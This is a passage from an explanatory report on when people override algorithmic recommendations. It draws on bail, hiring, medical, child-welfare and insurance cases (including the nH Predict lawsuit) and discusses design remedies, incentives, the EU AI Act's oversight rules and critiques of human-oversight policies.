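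The 0.2% figure also comes from a different kind of insurance. The complaint's footnotes trace it to a study by KFF, a health research organisation, of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021, but Potter repeats it as if it were about UnitedHealth's Medicare patients.

Potter also gives more relevant figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023, insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Nobody appealed the other 88%, so the share of all denials that an appeal would have reversed could be anywhere from about 10% to well over 90%. These figures cover many insurers and many kinds of care, so they don't measure nH Predict's accuracy either.

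Even a complete count of wrong denials would not give the tool's error rate, because it would leave out patients whose coverage continued. Not all appeals succeed, either. According to the complaint, two of the patients in the lawsuit, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry, repeatedly lost appeals to an outside reviewer.

### What the court has decided

No court has yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the original claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. Both depend on the company's plan documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that customers overpaid for their insurance because they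 paid for human review and did not get it.

UnitedHealth asked to limit discovery at first to whether the tool had replaced physicians for the patients named in the lawsuit. The court refused in September 2025, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Six months later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over records about performance evaluations, pay and discipline for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. The records go back to November 2017, before the company began using the tool, so they could show whether incentives changed when it did.

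The court found the records relevant, but it did not find that the company punished anyone for deviating from the tool, and it left for later in the case whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth also brought new managers and procedures. The court accepted that the company does not use nH Predict in rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, so changes in denials there need another explanation.

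*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May 2026, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to let them represent other patients in a class action, and set a trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed. At a hearing on 1 September, the court extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). It also let UnitedHealth amend its answer, and three days later the company filed the new version, which includes its denials of the target and the discipline.

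Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar lawsuit over the same tool. In its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025), Humana also denies using nH Predict to refuse coverage.

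## Whether overrides make decisions better or worse

Making overrides easier is worthwhile only if people override the wrong recommendations and not the correct ones. An override helps when the person has relevant information that the system lacks and gives it the right weight.

For example, suppose a scoring tool recommends releasing 100 defendants with the same low score, 20 of whom would miss court. A judge reads the files and detains ten of them. If the judge chose them for a reason unrelated to missing court, about two of the ten would have missed it, and so will about 18 of the 90 released, which is still 20%. If the judge spotted a real warning sign, perhaps six of the ten would have missed court, and the rate among those released falls to about 16%. But if the judge reacted to something more common among people who attend court, perhaps only one of the ten would have missed it, and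 the rate rises to about 21%, which is worse than if the judge had detained ten people at random.

### Missing outcomes and other aims

In real courts, nobody knows what the ten detained defendants would have done if released. Employers likewise don't know how the applicants they reject would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that the data for evaluating a new system come from decisions made under the old one.

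Researchers will miss any skill the judge has if they assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. The judge may have detained them because of something the score leaves out, such as a plan to leave the state, and researchers who make this assumption are treating that extra information as worthless.

Decision-makers may also have aims that the system does not take into account. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, calls this the omitted payoff problem (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). A judge may send a low-risk offender to prison because the crime was serious, and a researcher who counts only reoffending would record that as a mistake.

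### Bail judges compared with their algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a court where both problems were manageable. The data cover 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again), so the judges and the algorithm officially had the same aim.

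Some judges may override an algorithm because they want to release more or fewer people, even if they agree with its ranking of who is most dangerous. To account for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the judge's decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

Those 80% would include some people the judge had detained, so nobody had observed how they would behave if released. Cases went to whichever judge was on duty, so judges working similar shifts saw similar defendants. Some judges were much more lenient than others and released people whom a stricter judge would have detained. The researchers used the behaviour of those people to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

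For each risk score, the researchers took all defendants with that score or lower and compared each judge's release rate with the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if a judge had released everyone in the group.

On average, the judges' choices led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the algorithm's choices would have at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

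Judging by the overall misconduct rates, the judges' choices achieved little. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. These figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct, a lower rate than among those they released. Because the 14.7% estimate is uncertain, the true figure for the detained group could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

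Differences in what judges cared about probably don't explain the result. It was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, counted only new crimes, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to give more equal treatment to white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

### What the better judges did differently

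An estimated 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into high-skill and low-skill groups. They counted a judge as high-skill if the probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the high-skill group probably includes some judges who did worse. But on average, its misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

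Luck alone does not explain these differences, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

The high-skill judges did not override significantly less often than the others, and they had similar experience and political affiliations. Judges who had worked in law enforcement were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, and no other background characteristic clearly predicted performance. Both groups used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way.

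The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither was a strong sign of risk. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime, low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while those of high-skill judges hardly changed.

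In a survey, low-skill judges said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while high-skill judges said they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

Angelova and colleagues also built a model that predicted the decisions of high-skill and low-skill judges from the algorithm's inputs alone. The model captured the judges' general habits but not their departures from those habits in individual cases. High-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, and low-skill judges did worse. This suggests that information outside the algorithm's inputs improved the high-skill judges' decisions and harmed those of the low-skill judges.

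High-skill judges may have lower rates of defendant misconduct partly because they impose more conditions on release, and not only because they make better predictions. They were about 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions. If these measures reduced misconduct, these judges would have lower rates even if they had released the same people as other judges.

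### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The bail study compares judges who had an algorithm with the algorithm alone, so it doesn't show whether the same judges would have done better or worse without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) presented the first field experiment to test this, in Dane County, Wisconsin. A tool calculated risk scores and recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets a defendant go free without paying. In a randomly chosen half of the hearings, the judge saw the scores and the recommendation.

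*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The table shows the judge's decisions with and without the recommendation, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Judge's decision | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool, all cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
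| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

In these data, the judge agreed 70% of the time with recommendations from the tool that he or she had not seen, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report this figure as how often judges followed the recommendations. Seeing the recommendations raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points.

Random assignment also let the researchers compare the two groups despite the missing outcomes. Suppose 75 of every 100 defendants in each group would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge grants one to 60 of those 75 when the recommendation is hidden and to 57 when it is shown, the other 15 and 18 get cash bail needlessly. The researchers can count the 60 and the 57 but don't know the 75. Random assignment makes that number about the same in both groups, so whatever it is, they can conclude that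 showing the recommendation led to three more needless cash bail decisions per 100 defendants in this example.

Showing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. But a 5.6-point change in agreement would not alter accuracy much. If about 6 decisions in 100 changed and 60% of the changes were for the better, the error rate would fall by only about 1 percentage point, which would be very difficult to detect in 1,891 cases. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit, but it does not rule out a small one.

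The final results, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), show that the tool moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations but did not reduce missed court dates, new crimes or time in jail. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it.

They suggest two likely reasons, which are that the tool was poor at distinguishing high-risk defendants from low-risk ones and that cash bail deterred very few people. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave with a signature bond but not with cash bail. For defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, the tool reduced the use of signature bonds from 58% to 45%. If cash bail deterred 5% of the people affected, those 13 extra cash bail decisions per 100 defendants would prevent less than one person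 from offending. Bail decisions could become more accurate with almost no effect on crime.

The tool would also have done worse on its own than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail needlessly on more people. In the mid-Atlantic study, the algorithm did better than most judges, but Angelova and colleagues compared them at the same release rate, whereas the Dane County analysis used the tool's recommendations as they stood. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%. A tool that ranks defendants well can still make many needless bail recommendations if its designers set a strict cut-off.

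The two tools probably also differed in quality. The mid-Atlantic algorithm, which its developers had tested on local defendants, performed almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

### Managers, doctors and child welfare staff

In hiring, researchers can get around the missing outcomes by comparing managers who hire from similar pools. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced job tests for low-skilled service workers. Workers hired with the tests stayed about 15% longer than those hired without them. The researchers found that managers who appeared to hire against the test recommendations hired people who, on average, stayed for less time.

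These managers may have been biased or mistaken about the applicants, as the paper concludes. They could also have had aims that length of service doesn't measure, such as finding someone who would work hard for six months. A manager may also learn more from interviewing candidates for senior jobs, where a test leaves out more of what matters.

The medical evidence is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Jason Abaluck and colleagues on guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The research found that measurable differences in how patients would respond to treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do. Doctors may know when a guideline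 doesn't fit their case, although they may just be more confident.

Angelova and colleagues also describe a study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in which seeing an AI's predictions did not make radiologists more likely to reach the correct decision on average, unless they also received contextual information. Accurate predictions may therefore be of little use to experts who can't tell when to rely on them.

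Child welfare staff provided a clearer example of useful overrides. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a hotline for reports of child maltreatment. Staff saw a risk score for each call and decided whether a social worker should visit the family. A fault had made some scores wrong, and the researchers could later work out the correct ones.

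Staff were good at identifying calls whose scores were too low, and were more likely to send a social worker in those cases. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, a fault in the scoring had miscalculated information about families' previous contact with child welfare services, but staff could see the correct records. They used these records when judging the calls.

The results of the visits suggest many of these overrides were right. More than half of the visits to families whose displayed scores were between 11 and 15, but should have been higher, led the social worker to open a case. But nobody visited the families staff had screened out, some of whom may have needed help. In a 2022 draft of their bail paper, Angelova and colleagues point out that the hotline study can't measure how much human discretion improved accuracy overall.

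### Do professionals rely too much or too little?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from courts doesn't suggest judges over-rely on risk tools. The tools have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing decisions, and judges often override them. They also cite Stevenson and Doleac's study of a sentencing tool in Virginia, which found that the tool's influence declined over time. If judges had become more complacent as they got used to the tool, its influence should have grown.

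Laboratory and medical experiments seem to show the opposite. Students in the flight simulator followed most of the wrong instructions, and wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

Court studies mostly measure how far a tool changes decisions on average, while the experiments measure what people do when the advice is wrong. A judge who ignores a tool in most cases may still follow it in the cases where it is wrong, and a radiologist who follows some wrong suggestions may also reject many correct ones. People made both kinds of mistake in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, but rejecting correct advice did more damage.

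Studies also differ in their tasks and participants. A bail judge who has seen thousands of defendants may have firm views about who is dangerous, while someone with a weaker opinion has more reason to accept the system's answer. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that many laboratory studies use short, low-stakes tasks that need little expertise. Many also simulate the AI's advice, whereas real AI systems tend to make some of the same mistakes as people. A planted error in an easy case may be easier to notice than a real error in a hard one, so some experiments could understate over-reliance.

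Overrides also depend on the rules and on the consequences of disagreeing. The mid-Atlantic judges could override the algorithm for any reason. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses an AI's warning may face a lawsuit, and a Polish clerk had to justify every change in writing. But wanting to look independent can lead people to reject good advice.

In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, evaluators chose radiation doses for cancer patients before and after seeing an AI's advice. They changed 57% of their decisions for lung cancer patients and 47% for liver cancer patients. This is a much larger response than in Dane County, Wisconsin, but it doesn't establish over-reliance, since the AI's advice may have been right. Even a small adjustment to a dose also counted as a change, while the judge in Dane County had to switch from one kind of bail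 to another.

The results from Kentucky and Dane County can also be reconciled fairly easily. Albright's 30 to 40% increase in marginal cases was only about 5 or 6 percentage points, similar to the increase in agreement in Dane County. Kentucky's recommendations all favoured leniency, whereas Dane County's favoured cash bail in some cases and a signature bond in others, so the judge there could follow them more closely without becoming more lenient overall.

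A recommendation can also make judges much more lenient without changing their accuracy. Suppose it leads them to release ten more people. If five of those people would commit misconduct, the judges avoid five needless detentions but make five harmful releases, so the number of errors stays the same. If only two would, the judges make six fewer errors. We can't tell from Kentucky's release rate alone whether judges released the right people.

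### Where AI does better alone

In many tasks, people would now do better on average by accepting every recommendation. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. In an earlier review, Hemmer and colleagues found 53 articles that reported results for people alone, the algorithm alone and people with the algorithm. The combination did best in only 16.

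When a person and an AI see the same picture, the person has little information that the AI lacks. This is the case in face matching, where people decide whether two photographs show the same person. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that people with AI help were no more accurate than the AI alone in any of the earlier studies it discusses. Almog's freelancers also scored below the AI when they sorted blurred images.

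Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better by following the algorithm's ranking, even though they had information the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 95% of the judges did worse than a machine-learning model using the same inputs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe similar results from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail decisions. Judges there released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%.

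Dane County is an exception, since the judge did better than the tool. The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Like the tool, it would have imposed cash bail needlessly on more people than the judge did. But Llama 3 is far behind current models, so this result is weak evidence of how well a newer one would do.

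According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the risk tools in use generally rely on older statistical methods, and one review of pretrial tools found AUC scores between 0.64 and 0.73. An AUC score is the chance that a tool rates a randomly chosen person who goes on to commit misconduct as riskier than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A tool in this range ranks many such pairs in the wrong order, which leaves plenty of room for a person with better information to improve on it.

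The top 10% of judges in the mid-Atlantic study seem to have improved decisions by overriding the algorithm. A court that required every judge to follow it would lose these useful overrides along with the harmful ones. Exempting only the best judges would also be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them reliably.

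## Which changes help people override at the right moments

Courts can't reliably identify the judges whose overrides help, so changing the conditions under which everyone decides may be more practical. Which change helps depends on the cause of the problem. If a pharmacist never opens the blood test, a shorter override form won't help. Displaying information more clearly also won't help an officer whose manager counts overrides.

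### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people skip checks because they already have the system's answer, an organisation can hide that answer until they have given their own. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Other kinds make people wait for the advice or ask for it.

In the best-known test, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. Some designs showed the suggestion immediately. Others, called forcing designs, made people answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

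| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse with them than with no AI. The designs also didn't raise overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately. Rejecting good suggestions probably cancelled out most of the benefit of rejecting bad ones. The study pooled the three forcing designs and found no significant differences between them, so it doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

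The evidence is mixed for the common claim that people disliked the designs that worked. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but were not significantly less willing to use them often. Across all the designs, people handled wrong suggestions best when they liked and trusted the system least. The extra effort may have annoyed them, or they may have liked the AI less because they noticed its mistakes. People who enjoy demanding mental work showed the clearest dislike, and they also gained the most from the forcing designs.

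Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of decisions about violence risk in psychiatry, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias among 373 participants, particularly those who didn't enjoy demanding mental work. *Who Does What* cites research suggesting that such designs can make automation bias worse.

Counting correct answers may also miss some effects of a design. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared a system that recommends an answer with one that helps people weigh possible answers for themselves. The 290 participants performed equally well with both but needed less evidence to reach a decision when the system made a recommendation.

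Deciding first takes longer, because people have to work through every case unaided. The aneurysm software made reading faster, but radiologists would lose that advantage if they had to read each scan alone first. Deciding first also doesn't stop people from rejecting good advice. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people answered first and then rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted their answer. Deciding first therefore suits work where accepting wrong advice is the main danger. It may also reduce the blame radiologists face, as the mock jurors' verdicts on cases with two readings suggest.

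### Explanations that people can check

Another remedy is to make checking quicker. If a check always reveals an error, it is worthwhile when

time to check < chance that the advice is wrong × cost of an error

Suppose the advice is wrong 5% of the time and an error is as bad for the reviewer as 60 minutes of extra work. Then checking the advice is worthwhile only if it takes less than three minutes. An explanation that shortens the check from ten minutes to one gives the reviewer a reason to do it, but one that shortens it to eight minutes does not.

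*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats over-reliance as this kind of trade-off between effort and benefit. Consistent with this, according to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance across five studies with 731 people only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

For example, the pharmacist's software could show that it recommends the standard dose because the patient's kidney function was normal in a test three months ago. She would see that it had not used this morning's result. If the software instead showed that age contributed 40% to the recommendation and weight 25%, she would have nothing to check against the patient's record. Those percentages could still make the software look careful and so persuade her to accept the wrong dose.

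*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes research on which explanations help people judge when to follow an AI. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Some of the same researchers later found that showing how much each factor contributed to a recommendation had the same effect, but showing similar examples improved people's decisions. Kim and others found in 2025 that explanations from language models also made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency in the explanation.

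### Giving some recommendations less often

A judge who has checked the evidence but fears blame for a wrong override needs a different remedy. McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing the recommendations. They first show that a system should give a recommendation less often if people are too reluctant to reject it.

In their bail example, the tool recommends detention when its score, from 0 to 1, is above 0.5. The extra penalty of 4 leads the judge to detain too many people. The designer can reduce this problem by raising the tool's cut-off so that it recommends detention in fewer cases.

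Their second result is that the tool should give no recommendation when it is unsure. The table applies both results to the example, with the same costs as before.

| What the tool does | Cases with a recommendation to detain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends detention above 0.50 | 50% | 0.1953 |
| Recommends detention above 0.52, the best single cut-off | 48% | 0.1950 |
| Gives no recommendation between 0.34 and 0.68 | 32% | 0.1283 |

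Moving the cut-off hardly helps here. The general proof also covers only small extra penalties, and McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that in unusual cases the cut-off should move the other way.

Adding a "no recommendation" option cuts the loss by about a third, mostly by giving the judge more information rather than by reducing blame. When the tool gives no recommendation, the judge learns that its number is in the middle, which "detain" or "release" alone could not convey. A judge who faced no extra blame would benefit almost as much, with the expected loss falling from 0.1875 to 0.125.

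### Why withholding information can help

Hiding an exact risk score from a judge who would otherwise see it removes information, but McLaughlin and Spiess show that doing so can still improve decisions.

In McLaughlin and Spiess's second example, a needless detention and a harmful release each count as a loss of 1. The judge treats any score above 50% as a recommendation to detain, and a harmful release against that recommendation adds a further loss of 2. One group of defendants scores 52.5% and another scores 47.5%. The judge's own evidence would justify releasing 45% of the first group, but the added loss leads the judge to detain all of them. The second group scores below 50%, so the added loss doesn't apply and the judge makes the best possible decisions about them.

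Now suppose the tool hides all scores close to 50%. The judge loses a little information about the scores, but now treats both groups as average and uses his or her own evidence to decide, releasing half of each. This is the wrong choice for about 5% of each group. With 100 defendants in each group, the number of wrong choices falls from 45 to 10.

For a judge who faced no extra penalty, hiding the scores would only do harm. Hiding them also works only if people aren't blamed for mistakes made without a recommendation. If investigators later found that the hidden score was 52.5%, they might blame the judge anyway.

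People may also become more willing to accept an AI's advice when it sometimes gives none. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. About half knew that the AI would advise selectively, and it gave them no advice on two of the middle decisions. The others always received advice. The researchers compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's answer in the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

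Among the roughly 30% of people who rated their financial skills highest, the share who switched rose from 38.2% to 53.3% when the AI had sometimes given no advice. Among the rest, it fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers chose at random which decisions came without advice, so better advice doesn't explain the rise among self-rated experts.

But they may have been responding partly to worse advice in the comparison group. In cases where the first group received no advice, the AI told the comparison group to choose a particular good option, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. This could have made the AI seem tiresome. The AI also never gave wrong advice, so the experiment can't show whether people became better at rejecting bad advice.

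### Designing advice around what people know

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested several ways of choosing recommendations. In an online game, 1,083 people decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. They knew which role each applicant had applied for, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type. Every engineering applicant was a good hire, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants.

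One algorithm recommended whatever was most often right for each personality type. A second used the same rule but left out engineers, because people could already judge them. For one type, the first algorithm recommended hiring and the second did not, so people had to override the second to make the right choice about an engineer of that type. Two other algorithms gave no recommendation for some types.

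| Advice | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Most often right on its own | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Most often right, with some withheld | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Designed for non-engineers | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Designed for non-engineers, with some withheld | 80.1% | 28.2% |

People made the best decisions with advice that was less accurate on its own, and they overrode that advice more often. A manager who chose among the four systems by how often people followed their advice would have picked the worst one.

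Withholding some recommendations helped with the first algorithm, but the difference with the second could be due to chance. Someone who used the last version perfectly would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions, but McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that it was too complicated for people to use well.

Participants faced no extra blame for overriding the algorithm, so the game doesn't test the remedy for a judge who fears such blame. They could also see exactly how the algorithm worked and how many applicants of each kind there were. A real employer would first have to find out what its managers know that its algorithm doesn't, and the advice would become less suitable if that difference changed.

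### Reducing the penalty for a good override

Organisations can also change what happens to people who reject the advice, without changing the advice itself. One way is to tell everyone involved how often the system is wrong. Mock jurors who knew the error rates were more lenient towards radiologists, but this doesn't show whether radiologists would make better decisions if they expected jurors to know those rates.

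*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, set in a medical context, in which warnings reduced the influence of biased AI on people's decisions. A general warning is easy to give, but it doesn't identify which recommendations to reject. To provide more useful figures, a hospital would have to measure its system's errors on its own patients.

Employers can also reward useful corrections. In two experiments in *Bias in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Li and Fan found that biased outcomes became less common when people had an incentive to identify and correct biased predictions. Employers would have to check that the corrections were right, or people might make needless ones to earn the reward.

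A third change is to review agreements as well as overrides. The ICE audit covered only overrides, so an officer could avoid that scrutiny by agreeing with the tool. To remove this incentive, an auditor would have to review the same share of each, not the same number. Suppose officers make 10,000 decisions, 300 of them overrides. If the auditor reviews 150 of each kind, an override has a 50% chance of review and an agreement has a chance of about 1.5%. Reviewing 3% of each would make the risk equal, but the sample would contain 291 agreements and only 9 overrides, which may be too few to show what the tool is missing.

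Reviewers could also judge how someone reached a decision, whatever the outcome. Lerner and Tetlock's review supports this in general, but reviewers would need a good record, because people can misremember what they saw, as Mosier's pilots did. Lumbroso proposes recording what would have changed each important decision, in a form that someone else can test. A bail judge who now writes "flight risk" might instead write that the defendant was planning to leave the state and would otherwise have been released. A reviewer could then check whether the court officer had reported the plan, and whether the judge released similar defendants who had no such plan.

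Lumbroso developed this idea for people who supervise AI systems that write software, and illustrated it with examples rather than a controlled test. Keeping such a record would also take time. If an organisation required one only for overrides, the rule would discourage overrides, as other demands for written reasons do.

Organisations that set targets could protect staff who override advice in good faith. For example, an insurer could leave a patient's extra days out of a care coordinator's average if the medical notes supported a longer stay. Someone would have to check those notes, or coordinators could use the exemption to avoid the target.

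Warnings and rewards have some direct experimental support. Equal review and protected overrides are better treated as proposals, because the ICE audit and the dispute over nH Predict suggest why they might help but don't show what happens when an organisation adopts them.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending and the courts. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

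These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review, a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 addresses some causes of bad decisions better than others. Awareness of automation bias may help a little, but Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after learning about it. Giving people information also doesn't guarantee they will use it. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because drivers were misusing its automated steering. The company added more prominent alerts through a software update, with a written summary that drivers could ignore. US regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

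People can also have the right to override without having a good reason to use it. The Polish clerks could change a profile, and a loan officer who has to fill in an hour-long form can still reject a recommendation. A company could meet a narrow reading of Article 14 by providing an override button, even if its targets discouraged staff from pressing it. The requirement for effective oversight could support a stricter reading, in which regulators check whether people catch errors in practice.

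For systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks should help prevent one person from repeating the other's answer. But if both see the system's match before they begin, they may still make the same mistake.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

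Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool it might have rejected as too inaccurate, on the grounds that a person will catch the errors. When the person fails to catch them, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

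Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that requiring a person to review AI recommendations is not enough, because the recommendations influence the reviewer. It calls for further measures, including support for assessments of AI's effects and rules covering unintentional harm.

One reply is that Green's first criticism is too general. Child welfare staff noticed when a fault had made risk scores too low, and a minority of bail judges made better decisions than their court's algorithm. But most judges in that court did worse, so a government can't assume that a reviewer will help just because some do.

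Another reply, which Green himself proposes, is that institutions can test oversight before relying on it. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the tool. Green therefore objects to assuming that oversight works, which a test could show.

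A useful test would compare decisions made by people alone, the tool alone and people using the tool, under a realistic workload and the real rules on overrides. Dane County's randomised trial did part of this and found no clear benefit from showing the judge the tool's recommendations.

Rare errors make such tests difficult. If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases, a trial of 1,000 cases will contain about ten errors. A reviewer who catches six of them might have a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Planting 200 errors would narrow that range to about 7 percentage points either side of the result, but people who see so many errors may become more careful than they would be at work. The agency would also have to make sure no planted error affected a real person.

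The agency would also need to repeat the test whenever the tool changed substantially, because an override rate that improves decisions when the tool is weak can make them worse once the tool becomes more accurate.
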